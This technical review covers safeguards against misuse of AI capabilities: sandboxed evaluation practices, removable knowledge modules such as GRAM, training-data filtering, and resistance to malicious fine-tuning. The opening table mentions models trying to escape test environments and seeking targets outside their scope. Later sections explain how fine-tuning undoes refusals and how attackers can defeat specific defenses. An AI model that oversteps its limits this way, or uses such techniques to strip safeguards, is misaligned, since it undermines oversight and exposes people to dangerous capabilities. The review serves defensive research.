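|---|---|
| No internet access by default, confirmed before every evaluation | The network was open when everyone thought it was closed |
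| A supervised attempt by the model to escape, before testing starts | The environment may have unknown flaws, as in OpenAI's case |
| Confirmation that the exercise has a solution | Models search elsewhere when they can't complete a task |
| A prompt that states the permitted targets, actions and network limits | None of the four prompts listed the systems in scope |
| A live monitor that knows the scope, ends the run and alerts a person | The sessions lasted between about 10 and 34 hours of active work |

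Partners should also phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet," instead of claims, such as "You do not have internet access." The instruction remains correct even if someone misconfigures the network, whereas a model that believes the now-false claim has a reason to regard everything it reaches as fake.

Checking beforehand that an exercise has a solution doesn't catch a target that becomes unavailable later. The research model's target worked at the start but shut down after 24 hours, and the early Opus 4.6 cut off its own target during the session, so both exercises would have passed the check. The published practices don't call for a working command to end the task, although Anthropic's later experiment suggests that one would help.

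UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests and resumed most of its work around the start of October. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (UK AISI, 2026) lists tighter controls on internet access, live monitoring and redesigned evaluations among the changes.

A security firm can't adopt all of these rules for its paid work, because a penetration test has to reach a client's real computers. The model will find real certificates, employees and data there, so it can't treat realism as a signal to stop. The model needs an explicit list of the client's systems, a firewall that blocks everything else, and a supervisor or monitor with the same list. At the end of August, Anthropic was still developing companion practices for partners that use Mythos 5 outside evaluations.

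## Capabilities kept in removable modules

A model that wrongly treats an attack on a company as authorized can do little damage if it lacks the skills to carry it out. A developer could keep hacking skills in a separate part of the network and run that part only in authorized deployments. The provider can switch the part off when the model runs, which researchers call ablation, or delete it from the copies it distributes. A password-locked model, by contrast, keeps the skill in its weights whether or not the user has the password.

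### Filtering the training data

Researchers compare removable modules with data filtering, in which a classifier labels the training text and the developer discards whatever covers the dangerous subject. Filters miss some dangerous text and flag some harmless text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites a classifier that caught 98% of hazardous biology text, but only 44% of what it flagged was hazardous. Using it meant discarding over 8% of the training data.

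Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents, so a harmless article could lose one medical sentence and keep the rest. They tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology, because they couldn't afford to train models large enough to show dangerous skills. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Models trained on token-filtered data also scored around chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss in biology.

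Each filtered version needs its own training run. A provider would need 16 runs to cover every combination of four subjects that can each be included or excluded, and Anthropic considers even two runs prohibitively expensive for the largest models.

### Controlling where a network learns

A network learns by small corrections. After each prediction, the training software calculates how a change in each weight would affect the error. This number is the weight's gradient. The software then adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, so any weight can pick up a little of any subject. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed blocking some of these corrections, depending on the text. In the simplest form, a weight *w* changes to

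*w* − *ηmg*,

where *g* is the gradient, *η* a small step size and *m* a mask that the developer chooses. With a step size of 0.1 and a gradient of 0.4, a weight falls by 0.04 if *m* is 1 and stays the same if *m* is 0. A developer who sets *m* to 0 outside the virology region whenever the model reads about viruses forces that region to do the learning.

The method also isolates some of what the model learns from unlabeled text. Cloud and colleagues trained a model with a single number in its internal state reserved for the word "California" and no other word. That number came to represent Oregon, Texas and Sacramento as well. They call this absorption. Their explanation is that labeled text creates useful features in the reserved region, and the model then uses those features to predict related text too. This reduces its errors on the related text, so the rest of the network is less likely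 to learn the same thing.

However, switching the region off could harm the rest of the model. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words related to virology in a model with 0.7 billion weights. Switching the region off raised the loss, a score that increases as predictions get worse, more on ordinary web text than on the hazardous biology text. The researchers had to repair the model with a little more training on ordinary text. After this repair and retraining on two biology examples, the loss was still 0.182 higher than before on biology but only 0.032 higher on web text.

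Shilov and colleagues developed an improved version, selective gradient masking (SGTM), which trains on part of the general text with the removable weights switched off so that the model learns to work without them. To test absorption, they trained a small bilingual model with 20% of the Spanish text unlabeled, then removed Spanish. The rest of the network had learned only as much Spanish from those 144 million unlabeled tokens as it would have from 965,000 tokens, less than 1% as many, in ordinary training.

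SGTM was better at producing the restricted version than the full one. In a model trained on Wikipedia, the settings that removed biology knowledge best left the full version with only about as much of it as an ordinary model trained with 15% of the computation. Looser settings raised that figure to 70%, but they also raised the restricted version's figure from 1% to 12%, so a provider that wants to sell both versions needs a better compromise.

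### How GRAM divides the network

Roland and colleagues at AE Studio and Anthropic published GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules) in July 2026. It is designed to make every version of a model perform well on the subjects that version is supposed to know.

Each layer of a typical language model contains a block that combines information from different tokens and a second block that processes each token separately. GRAM treats the second block as a core and adds one small module beside it for each restricted subject. If *h* is the layer's input, the output is

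*m*₁*E*₁(*h*) + *m*₂*E*₂(*h*) + … + *m*₅*E*₅(*h*).

*E*₁ is the core, and the other four are modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialized code. Each *m* is 1 if its part is on and 0 if it is off, and *m*₁ is always 1. Suppose that for some input the core produces (3, 1), the cybersecurity module produces (−1, 2) and the virology module produces (2, 2). With only the cybersecurity module on, the layer passes on (3, 1) + (−1, 2) = (2, 3). With every module off, it passes on the core's output, (3, 1).

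The modules specialize because the developer controls which parts take part in each batch of training text and which parts learn from it. In the main experiment, the rules were:

| Text in the batch | Parts that make the prediction | Parts that learn |
|---|---|---|
| General | The core, plus one random module in 20% of batches | Every part that took part |
| Virology | The core and the virology module | The virology module always, the shared weights in half of the batches |

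The other three subjects work the same way as virology. The shared weights include the core and everything else outside the modules, so half of the virology batches leave traces that remain after ablation. Activating a random module in some general batches trains the core to work well with or without an active module.

### Four switches and sixteen versions

Each module can be on or off, so one training run with four modules gives 16 versions. Roland and colleagues report results for the six versions with none, one or all of the modules on, but not for the ten with two or three.

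Each module has about a tenth of the core's width. In a model with 800 million weights, the four modules add 197 million. Filtering would require storing and serving a complete model for each version.

A provider can also turn a module partly on by multiplying its output by a number between 0 and 1. As Roland and colleagues raised this number, performance on the module's subject rose steadily while general performance stayed the same.

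The provider could give the security firm in the earlier examples a copy that includes the cybersecurity module but not the other three. An administrator who copied the weights would then have no virology module to switch on. The dishonest employee could still misuse the cybersecurity module.

### The compute ratio

Loss is hard to interpret because models improve quickly at first and then very slowly. Roland and colleagues therefore convert it into training time. They train an ordinary model, the baseline, on all the data and record its loss along the way. For any other version, the compute ratio is

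steps the baseline needed to reach that version's loss / steps in the baseline's whole training.

Suppose the baseline trains for 20,000 steps and finishes with a loss of 2.500 on virology text. With the virology module off, a GRAM model has a loss of 2.627, which the baseline reached at step 12,200. The compute ratio is 12,200 / 20,000 = 0.61, so the restricted model still predicts virology text as well as the baseline did after 61% of its training. A ratio of 0 would mean the model did no better than an untrained one, and a ratio above 1 would mean it did better than the fully trained baseline.

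The researchers fit a smooth curve to the recorded losses in order to read off the steps. In a simplified version of their curve, the loss after *s* steps is *As*⁻ᵅ, where *A* and *α* are constants, and the ratio becomes

(baseline's final loss / version's loss)¹ᐟᵅ.

If *α* is 0.1, the example gives (2.500 / 2.627)¹⁰, which is again 0.61, so a loss only 5% higher corresponds to 39% less training. A large gap in compute ratio can therefore reflect a small difference in how well the model predicts text, and it doesn't directly show which tasks the model can no longer do.

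### Children's stories with a missing topic

The first test used 2 million artificial children's stories on 48 topics. Roland and colleagues trained a model with 26 million weights, in which four topics each had their own module and the other 44 were left to the core. One story began with a boy waking to a strange whirring sound. With the alien module on, the model wrote that he found a small, glowing alien in the yard, and with it off, that he found tiny robots working in the fields.

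The table gives average compute ratios. LoRA here means training a model without the four topics and then adding an adapter for each. MaxEnt is an unlearning method. The last column gives results after the researchers fine-tuned the restricted models on a small sample of the removed topics.

| Method | Other topics | Topics kept | Topics removed | Topics removed, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
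| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| LoRA | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM comes very close to filtering on every measure. For stories about a deadline, one of the removed topics, GRAM scored 0.61 and filtering scored 0.65. Scores for removed topics are fairly high even with filtering, probably because a model can learn most of what it needs to write a story about aliens or deadlines from 44 other topics.

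On the stories, the results also depended on how much the shared weights learned from the restricted topics. When the weights learned nothing from those topics, the average ratio was 0.88 for topics kept and 0.69 for topics removed. When they learned from every batch, the ratios rose to 1.04 and 0.89, and fine-tuning raised the second to 0.97. GRAM has the same conflict as SGTM between a good full version and a good restricted one, though it lets the developer choose the balance.

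Adding modules did little harm. With up to 20 topics in separate modules and the total amount of restricted text held constant, the ratio stayed around 0.9 for topics kept and between 0.65 and 0.74 for topics removed.

### Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp

The second test used real text and models with 800 million weights. The general data was 16 billion tokens of web pages, code and scientific papers. The four restricted subjects had about 40 million tokens each: papers on virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics, and code in Lisp, an uncommon programming language that stood in for a company's private code. GRAM and LoRA performed about as well as five separately filtered models while using a fifth of the training computation. Fine-tuning undid most of MaxEnt's suppression but much less of the suppression from the other methods.

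The researchers also ran a smaller comparison, only once, using models with 200 million weights. GRAM scored 0.99 on general text, 1.11 on subjects kept and 0.69 on subjects removed. These good results depended on how the training software combined batches. A simpler method let general text dilute the modules' updates, and the score for subjects kept dropped to 0.75.

A score of 0.69 looks poor compared with Rathi and Radford's result, which would be a ratio of about 0.00014. Much of the difference probably comes from the relevant text that remained in the training data. Rathi and Radford searched all their training text for medical tokens. Roland and colleagues labeled whole datasets, so a web page about viruses counted as general text and the core could learn from it. The filtered models used for comparison could learn from such pages too. The experiment is therefore good evidence that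 GRAM can imitate filtering, but weaker evidence that a restricted model knows little virology.

The third test covered seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights, with only virology kept. The larger the model, the further it fell behind its baseline on the removed subjects. Roland and colleagues suggest that small models mostly learn general features of language, which transfer to every subject, while large ones also learn facts that appear only in the restricted text. The larger models were still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms, so a very large model without its virology module may know more virology than a small model with one.

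Larger models also recovered less of a removed subject when the researchers fine-tuned them on it. But the fine-tuning sample stayed at about half a million tokens while the training data grew with the model, so the sample fell from roughly 22% of a subject's training text for the smallest model to 0.2% for the largest. Some of the improvement therefore comes from a relatively weaker attack.

### When half the labels are missing

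Nobody can label all the text in a large training set correctly. To simulate this, Roland and colleagues hid half the labels when training models with 400 million weights. Filtering and LoRA treated the unlabeled text as general. GRAM switched on every module for the unlabeled text and updated all the weights.

| Method | General text | Subjects removed |
|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| Filtering | 0.99 | 0.85 |
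| LoRA | Not stated | 0.85 |

Filtering fails here because the model still trains on half of the restricted text. With GRAM, each module had already specialized by training on the labeled text and seems to have absorbed much of the unlabeled text on its subject. Roland and colleagues offer this explanation tentatively, but Shilov and colleagues observed that unlabeled Spanish text mainly changed the weights reserved for Spanish.

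This is GRAM's most useful advantage if it holds up in practice, because GRAM beats the standard that is supposed to be best at removal. But the researchers hid labels at random, whereas real classifiers are more likely to miss unusual text, such as a dangerous method described in an ordinary chemistry paper. A module that has never seen anything similar may not absorb such text.

### LoRA as a competitor

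LoRA did about as well as GRAM in the main experiment and is simpler. The developer trains one model on general data, freezes it, and trains a small adapter for each subject on a mixture of that subject and general text. Many providers already know how to serve adapters. If the labels are accurate, removal is also cleaner with LoRA, because the frozen model never learned from the restricted text, while GRAM's shared weights learned from half of it. In the comparison at 200 million weights, LoRA scored 0.61 on removed subjects, better than GRAM's 0.69, but 0.90 on kept subjects, worse than GRAM's 1.11.

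LoRA works less well when a customer needs several subjects at once. With all four adapters on, its performance fell in every category. GRAM's virology score stayed the same with one module or four, even though the model had never trained with all four on. Roland and colleagues don't yet know why. They suspect their test favored LoRA, because each subject had little text and small adapters may not be able to learn much more.

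The structure of the removable part seems to matter less than how it is trained. GRAM built with adapters still performed like GRAM, and small modules trained the way LoRA was trained performed like LoRA. LoRA looks like the better first choice for a provider with good labels and customers who each need one subject. GRAM becomes more attractive when labels are poor or customers need combinations of subjects.

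### Authorization that a prompt cannot change

GRAM determines what knowledge each version of a model contains, but other software has to select which version each customer gets. *Policy-Masked Private Experts* (Huang and Singh, August 2026) focuses on that selection. Its design uses mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small blocks called experts. For every token, a router scores the experts and runs only those with the highest scores.

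Huang and Singh added 16 private experts to each of two layers and left the original, public experts unchanged. Each request arrives with a yes-or-no permission from the provider's identity system. If the permission is missing or in the wrong format, the system treats it as no. Nothing in the prompt can change the permission, so users have no key to type or share.

The system applies the permission before the router selects experts. Suppose two public experts score 2.1 and 0.4, two private experts score 3.0 and 1.7, and the layer runs the two with the highest scores. Without this control, the router would select the experts with scores of 3.0 and 2.1. For an unauthorized request, the system adds minus infinity to both private scores, so the router can select only the public experts. For an authorized request, it adds minus infinity to both public scores, so only the private experts run in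 that layer.

Huang and Singh separate three claims that are easy to confuse:

| Claim | How they tested it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized requests never run a private expert | 96 cases that the system should deny, including false claims of authority and malformed permissions | No private expert ran |
| Training changes only the private experts | Fingerprints of all other weights before and after training | No change |
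| The private experts make the model more useful | Four comparisons on tasks where the model calls outside software tools | Three improvements, one result close to zero |

Qwen3‑30B‑A3B, the larger of the two models, improved from 50.7% to 72.0% on one set of tasks and from 56% to 61% on another, but its score fell from 15.0% to 14.4% on a third set, which the researchers kept sealed until the end. DeepSeek‑V2‑Lite improved from 9% to 36% on its only set.

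They also put a permission check in front of a LoRA adapter of the same size. The adapter was nearly as useful as the private experts on the tasks with the largest gain for Qwen, but parts of it still ran 1,225 times for requests the check had denied. This was only 0.04% of the number of runs for allowed requests, and a better implementation might reduce it to zero. But an auditor who had seen only the switch setting would have wrongly concluded that the adapter was off.

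The guarantee covers only which weights ran. Huang and Singh don't claim that the public part of the model lacks the capability. They tested tool use, not virology or hacking. They also assume that an attacker can't alter the weights, the software or the machine, which is more realistic on a provider's servers than in a customer's building.

### Entangled subjects

Two capabilities are entangled when they depend on some of the same knowledge, as making vaccines and making biological weapons do. If both require a certain laboratory skill, removing that skill from a model weakens both, so modules can separate the two capabilities only where they depend on different knowledge.

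Shilov and colleagues measured how much worse their Wikipedia model performed on neighboring subjects when they removed biology from it. The table shows their figures converted to the compute-ratio scale, though they fitted their curves across models of different sizes.

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering out biology articles | 0.05 | 0.93 | 1.10 |
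| Filtering out the neighboring subjects too | 0.04 | 0.33 | 1.15 |
| SGTM | 0.01 | 0.62 | 0.95 |

The filtered models beat the baseline on general knowledge because they were trained on more general text with the computation that filtering saved. SGTM removed the most biology, but its performance on neighboring subjects fell to what the baseline would have reached with 62% of the computation. Some of that loss may be unavoidable, since articles about medicine contain biology. SGTM still had a better trade-off than either filter, retaining less biology at any given level of performance on the neighboring subjects.

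Rathi and Radford's results are more encouraging, because their models lost medical knowledge but kept knowledge of biology. That may be easier than the reverse, since a student can learn a lot about cells without learning how to treat patients, while learning medicine without biology is much harder.

The GRAM experiments provide little evidence about this problem. Lisp looks quite different from other programming languages, and the researchers didn't measure subjects close to virology separately. Their general score averages over web pages, code and papers, so damage limited to microbiology might hardly change it. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that clean separation may be impossible for some subjects with any method. Cloud and colleagues claim only that routing could make the trade-off more efficient.

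Cybersecurity may be the worst case for removable modules. A module could plausibly separate cybersecurity from virology, but separating attack from defense would be harder, because penetration testers attack a client's systems to help defend them.

### Obstacles to using GRAM in products

When the research appeared in July 2026, Anthropic had not used GRAM in any production model and was not sure it ever would. Adding it to a commercial training system would take considerable work, and developers may not want the extra complexity. The largest model tested had 5 billion weights, far fewer than the leading commercial models.

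Nobody knows whether the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant would strengthen or weaken GRAM's separation between core and module. For example, if a developer trains the finished model on conversations about viruses without controlling which weights change, the core could learn some of what the module was meant to hold. Rathi and Radford found that token-filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did, but their models had no removable parts.

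The GRAM tests also measured how well models predict text, not whether they can help someone carry out an experiment or break into a computer. Prediction is usually a good guide to ability, but a model could lose a lot of detail about viruses and still help with one dangerous step. A user could also supply the missing knowledge in the prompt. Shilov and colleagues expect SGTM to be vulnerable to this and recommend it only as one of several layers of protection.

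The fine-tuning tests assumed an attacker with little data. Roland and colleagues expect that someone with much more text or computation would partly restore a removed capability, even in a filtered model. In a longer test on Wikipedia, a model trained with SGTM returned to the baseline's level in biology after fine-tuning on 92 million tokens of biology text. The model with only biology articles filtered out took 85 million, and one that had unlearned biology after ordinary training took 13 million.

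## Resistance to fine-tuning after the weights are released

Someone who holds a model's weights can keep training it, and with enough of the right data can teach it most things its developer tried to keep out. A safeguard's tamper resistance is how much of this training it can withstand. Account checks, attestation and encryption all try to keep outsiders from altering the weights. A password lock needs the same protection, because training on a single demonstration can unlock the model. If that protection fails or the developer publishes the weights, tamper resistance is the remaining defense.

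### What it costs to undo a safeguard

Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues (2026), in *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*, define the cost of adapting a model as the cost of the cheapest method that reaches a chosen level of performance. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, add that the model must stay useful, because a model that has lost both its refusals and its competence is little help to a criminal. Together these ideas give a definition of tamper resistance. If *S* is a way of tampering, then

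*R* = the smallest cost(*S*) for which harm(*S*) ≥ *h* and usefulness(*S*) ≥ *u*.

Suppose testers know three ways to undo a safeguard. One costs $40,000, another $900, and a third $50, but the third ruins the model. *R* is then at most $900, and that limit drops to $200 if someone finds a working method at that price. A test can therefore overstate a model's resistance, because the testers may have missed the cheapest working method.

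Fine-tuning takes data, computation and skill, but most papers report only the number of training tokens or steps. A step is one adjustment of the weights after a batch of examples. Batches differ in size, so 500 steps in one paper may involve far more training than 500 steps in another.

Tamper resistance restrains everyone who holds the weights, including authorized users, so it isn't itself a binding. If a provider gives the security firm a copy without virology, tamper resistance determines how hard it would be for the firm's administrator to train virology back in. It still supports some bindings, because withholding GRAM's virology module or AdaLoc's key protects little if the holder can easily retrain what is missing.

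### Training against simulated tampering

TAR, a method from 2024, simulates fine-tuning attacks during training to try to make a safeguard survive them. In an inner loop, the developer runs several steps of harmful fine-tuning on a copy of the model. In an outer loop, the developer adjusts the original so that the copy would still behave safely after such an attack. Every adjustment needs a new simulated attack, so simulating long attacks takes a lot of compute.

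*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) proposes a cheaper method called PATCHER. It simulates one long attack, records the total change *δ* that the attack makes to the weights *θ*, and reuses *δ* for many adjustments. The developer minimizes

*αL*(*θ* + *δ*) + (1 − *α*)*L*(*θ*),

where *L* is low when the model gives safe answers and *α* sets how much the attacked version counts. The second term keeps the model safe before any attack.

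In tests on a model with 1.5 billion weights, PATCHER's protection depended heavily on the attacker's data. After fine-tuning on one harmful dataset, the PATCHER model complied with 18.2% of the requests in a standard test, compared with 56.0% for a model with ordinary safety training and 91.2% for TAR. After fine-tuning on another dataset, PATCHER's rate was 71.4%, only slightly below the ordinary model's 76.1%.

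### Disturbing internal representations

Other defenses change the model's internal states for harmful text. Representation noising, also from 2024, trains the model so that these states look like random noise. RMU, an unlearning method, pushes the states for a chosen subject towards a random direction and is designed to leave the states for other text unchanged. Circuit breaking is designed to make the states for harmful text unrelated to those the model had before training, with a cosine similarity of 0.

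These methods work fairly well against people who can only send prompts, but a little fine-tuning can undo them. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports how many fine-tuning steps models with 8 billion weights needed to reach 60% on a public test of weapons-related biology knowledge. In the fastest runs, an undefended model took 10 steps, one defended with RMU about 23, one with representation noising 30 and one with TAR about 66.

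These defenses probably fail because they hide the knowledge without removing it from the weights. Circuit breaking quickly failed even when researchers fine-tuned a model on harmless encyclopedia articles. A company that fine-tunes such a model on its own documents could accidentally remove the safeguard.

### Deep Ignorance

Data filtering leaves the model with less knowledge to uncover. To test how long this protection lasts, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (*Deep Ignorance*, 2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They wanted the models to know as little as possible about biology useful for weapons.

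The filter first searched every document for terms on a blocklist, which another model had compiled from 24,453 documents on the subject. More than 90% of the training documents contained too few of these terms to need further checking. In the two-stage version, a small classifier checked the remaining documents, and those it classified as hazardous were discarded. The classifier used less than 1% as much computation as training the model. A stronger version skipped the classifier and discarded every document that the blocklist flagged, about 8% of the pre-training documents.

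The researchers also had to correct the test, because always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original multiple-choice questions. They removed the questions that three other models could answer from the choices alone, which left 868. For a second test of 1,076 questions, they scored each possible answer separately so that the model couldn't compare the choices. The filtered models scored about as well as random guessing on this second test and showed no loss in unrelated subjects.

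The team then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the filtered subject. The filtered models substantially resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as the best earlier defenses. Fine-tuning on harmless articles didn't improve their scores on the filtered biology.

Filtering does not stop a model from using information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a scientific abstract containing the answer, the filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no defense they tested withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied documents. A provider that keeps its weights private could make use of this weakness by filtering the model and letting only trusted users connect it to a database of the missing knowledge. This would be a fairly simple way to tie the capability to an authorized setting.

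Filtering also seems to work better on knowledge than on tendencies. Models trained without toxic text did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is because helping with advanced biology requires precise facts that come from a small part of the training data, while being rude or trying to comply with a harmful request requires no rare facts.

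Casper and colleagues find that filtering has a similarly mixed record across the field. Filtering out a whole area of science has produced fairly durable safeguards, while filtering out narrower topics has not, and one study found a filter ineffective on OpenAI's gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can limit a model's ability to attack computers without also limiting its ability to defend them, so the evidence for filtering is weakest in the security firm's own area.

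### Whether 10,000 steps is a lot

O'Brien and colleagues doubt that 10,000 steps is enough. Anyone who can run 100 steps already has the equipment and skill to run thousands more at little extra cost. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one of the *Deep Ignorance* fine-tuning runs would cost about $50 in computing time.

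That estimate assumes that the attacker has suitable data, which may be much harder to get. The fine-tuning text in *Deep Ignorance* came from a collection that cost more than $200,000 to make, including its tests. O'Brien and colleagues expect genuinely dangerous material to be even harder to assemble, though they don't know how good it would have to be.

Maiwald and colleagues tested fine-tuning when the removed data is available. They trained protein models, which learn patterns in biological sequences instead of text, without viral proteins. This filtering weakened the models on viruses and barely affected them elsewhere, and the effect was stronger in larger models. Fine-tuning on the removed proteins then restored the lost performance. For the largest model, with 3 billion weights, this cost about $80 in computing time.

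Resistance to fine-tuning may increase with model size, but the evidence conflicts. Maiwald and colleagues found that larger protein models needed more fine-tuning, both in total and as a share of their original training, whereas Rathi and Radford found that larger language models needed less as a share of the computation used in pre-training. Rathi and Radford agree with O'Brien and colleagues that filtering training data resists fine-tuning better than unlearning does. In Rathi and Radford's largest model, restoring medical knowledge took 13 times as much text after the strictest token filtering as after unlearning with RMU.

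A developer can also use the discarded documents to strengthen the filter. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, trained models on text with most of the medical documents removed. After every 50 ordinary steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of those documents. They then counted the millions of tokens of medical papers that each model needed to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model did:

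| Model size (weights) | Filtering documents | Filtering tokens | Filtering documents, then RMU | Filtering documents, with DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

For the largest model, DETER increased the required fine-tuning about twentyfold over document filtering. The advantage grew with model size, and general performance hardly declined. But 2.09 million tokens is only about one ten-thousandth of the model's training text. After further fine-tuning, the DETER models were also no worse at medical questions than the token-filtered ones.

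These token counts are far below the 305 million in *Deep Ignorance*, probably because the two studies measured different things. A model can learn to predict the next word of a medical paper long before it can answer questions on the subject. The choice of test matters just as much. In Rosati and colleagues' comparison, a *Deep Ignorance* model reached the 60% target after about 126 steps. Even the unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* model had scored only about 50% on the public version of that test, so the fine-tuning may have taught the filtered model both some biology and how to do well on the test's questions. A claim that a model resists 10,000 steps is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the data, the test and the target score.

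### TamperBench

Defenses that preserve refusals are even harder to compare. Hossain and colleagues found that the papers proposing four well-known defenses used different attacks and tests of safety and usefulness. Researchers often reported that their own defenses withstood thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but outside teams could usually undo the best of them within several hundred.

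TamperBench, published in February 2026, runs the same tests on every model. It covers nine kinds of tampering. Two are ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data, six are deliberate fine-tuning on harmful data, and one interferes with the model's internal state while it runs. For each combination of model and attack, the researchers tried 40 configurations and kept the most harmful one that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than 10%. This limit excludes models that comply with everything but have become too incompetent to help.

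They scored harmful answers from 0 to 1, according to whether the model complied and how specific and convincing it was. All 21 models could be pushed above 0.74. Those 21 included five versions of Llama 3 8B with published defenses, and only two of the five showed even partial improvement:

| Version of Llama 3 8B | Worst harm score after tampering | General knowledge before tampering |
|---|---|---|
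| No added defense | 0.88 | About 45% |
| CRL, an extension of circuit breaking | 0.87 | About 45% |
| TAR | 0.76 | About 18% |

CRL helped mainly against accidental harm. After fine-tuning on harmless data, the model defended with CRL had an average harm score of 0.26, compared with 0.35 for the undefended model. TAR slightly reduced deliberate harm but made the model much worse at everything else. Some of this decline occurred because the model ignored the required answer format, but it also got many more questions wrong.

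The researchers also applied seven defenses themselves to three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks while preserving the model's usefulness. When tuned against a particular weak attack, one defense, Booster, reduced the harm score after that attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on one model. Under the full-strength version, the harm score was still at least 0.82 with every tuned defense. Some earlier papers were probably optimistic because their defenses were designed for weaker attackers.

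The results are strong evidence against current defenses of refusals in models with up to 8 billion weights. Preliminary tests on models with 32 and 70 billion weights gave similar results. But Hossain and colleagues did not test filtered models, so their findings don't contradict *Deep Ignorance*.

### Spectral deformation

Rosati and colleagues tried to slow down further training on any subject. Training is like walking downhill on a surface whose height is the model's error. If the surface curves sharply, a large step overshoots the bottom and can increase the error, so the person training the model has to take tiny steps.

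A model with two weights shows how a developer can increase the curvature without changing any answers. Suppose the model multiplies its input by 2 and then by 3. If the developer changes the weights to 2,000 and 0.003, the output is still six times the input. Suppose also that the input is 1 and the error is half the squared difference between the output and its target. Where the error is lowest, the greatest curvature is the sum of the squared weights, which rises from 13 to about 4 million. Training overshoots when the step size exceeds 2 divided by the curvature, so the limit falls from about 0.15 to 0.0000005. Rosati and colleagues found that many language models stop learning when the step size falls below 0.000001.

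Spectral deformation applies this idea to whole layers. A layer stretches its input by different amounts in different directions, and these amounts are called singular values. The method multiplies a few of the largest singular values by a huge number and adds a layer that cancels the effect on the output. If *L* is the steepest curvature, *d* the distance to a solution and *ε* the desired precision, their worst-case bound on the number of training steps grows as

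(*Ld* / *ε*)².

Doubling the curvature therefore quadruples the bound.

Applying the method to a model with 20 billion weights took less than 15 seconds. On an 8-billion-weight model, even a multiplier of one billion changed scores on ordinary tests by at most about one point. With a multiplier of 10,000, training meant to restore that model's unlearned biology knowledge broke down almost immediately at all five step sizes tested. The method also blocks harmless fine-tuning, so the security firm couldn't train a protected model to write reports in the firm's style.

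### What slowing training can guarantee

Rosati and colleagues also proved a limit on their own method and others like it. Their argument has three parts:

1. Slowing training reliably requires high curvature. Other options, such as trapping the model in a poor solution or moving it far from a good one, are impractical or ineffective.
2. Under standard assumptions about neural networks, only changes to the weights can raise the curvature without limit while leaving the model's answers the same.
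3. If *M* is the largest singular value in the protected weights, someone who understands the defense can reduce it to *M*¹ᐟᵏ by making the model at most about *k* times as large.

If *M* is one million, an attacker can bring it down to 100 by making the model three times as large, or to 10 by making it six times as large. The defender can choose an enormous *M*, but must square it to double the model size an informed attacker needs. In a test on a model with 360 million weights, the attacker needed roughly 4, 6 and 10 times as many weights to overcome multipliers of 100,000, one million and ten million, respectively. The largest resulting model needed only 9.3 gigabytes of memory.

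The guarantee is therefore useful only against people who use standard training methods and don't try to get around the defense. Rosati and colleagues call this the safety regime, which includes companies that might remove a safeguard by accident. In the security regime, where an attacker knows about the defense, it only makes the attack more expensive, and a well-funded group could easily afford the increase. Rosati and colleagues suggest hardware attestation and special forms of encryption as possible ways to get real security guarantees.

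The theorem doesn't show that every form of tamper resistance fails this way. A model trained on filtered data lacks knowledge that the attacker still has to find and teach it, and changing the shape of the error surface doesn't supply that knowledge.

### Low-rank residual distillation

Sakamoto and colleagues make each training step require more memory or computation instead of relying on curvature. A computer running a model can discard most intermediate results after using them, but to train the model it must keep or recalculate them to work out how each weight affected the error. A model with many more intermediate results can therefore need about the same resources to run but far more to train.

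Their method, DLR-Lock, replaces one large block in each layer with a chain of about 140 small ones. If *h* is the internal state, each small block computes

new *h* = *h* + *aUσ*(*Vh*),

leaving out a rescaling step. *V* compresses the state to a short list of numbers, *σ* is a simple nonlinear function, *U* expands the list again, and *a* sets the size of the change. The chain has about as many weights as the original block. The developer first trains each chain to imitate the block it replaces, then trains the whole model to match the original's predictions.

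Locking a model with 0.6 billion weights lowered its score on MMLU from 40.3% to 36.8% and its score on an easy science test from 55.9% to 50.7%. Locking also slowed an 8-billion-weight model, which took 1.22 times as long to read a long passage and 2.35 times as long to read the same amount of text in short pieces.

When Sakamoto and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller model, the locked version needed 4.8 times as many tokens to reach its best result as the unlocked version needed to match it. The locked version also had to repeat some calculations, which increased the compute per token by a third. Together, these raised the compute needed for the same result by a factor of at least 6.4. The locked version never matched the unlocked version's best result. With ordinary software, it took 109 times as much GPU time, but Sakamoto and colleagues say this overstates the difference for an attacker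 with better software.

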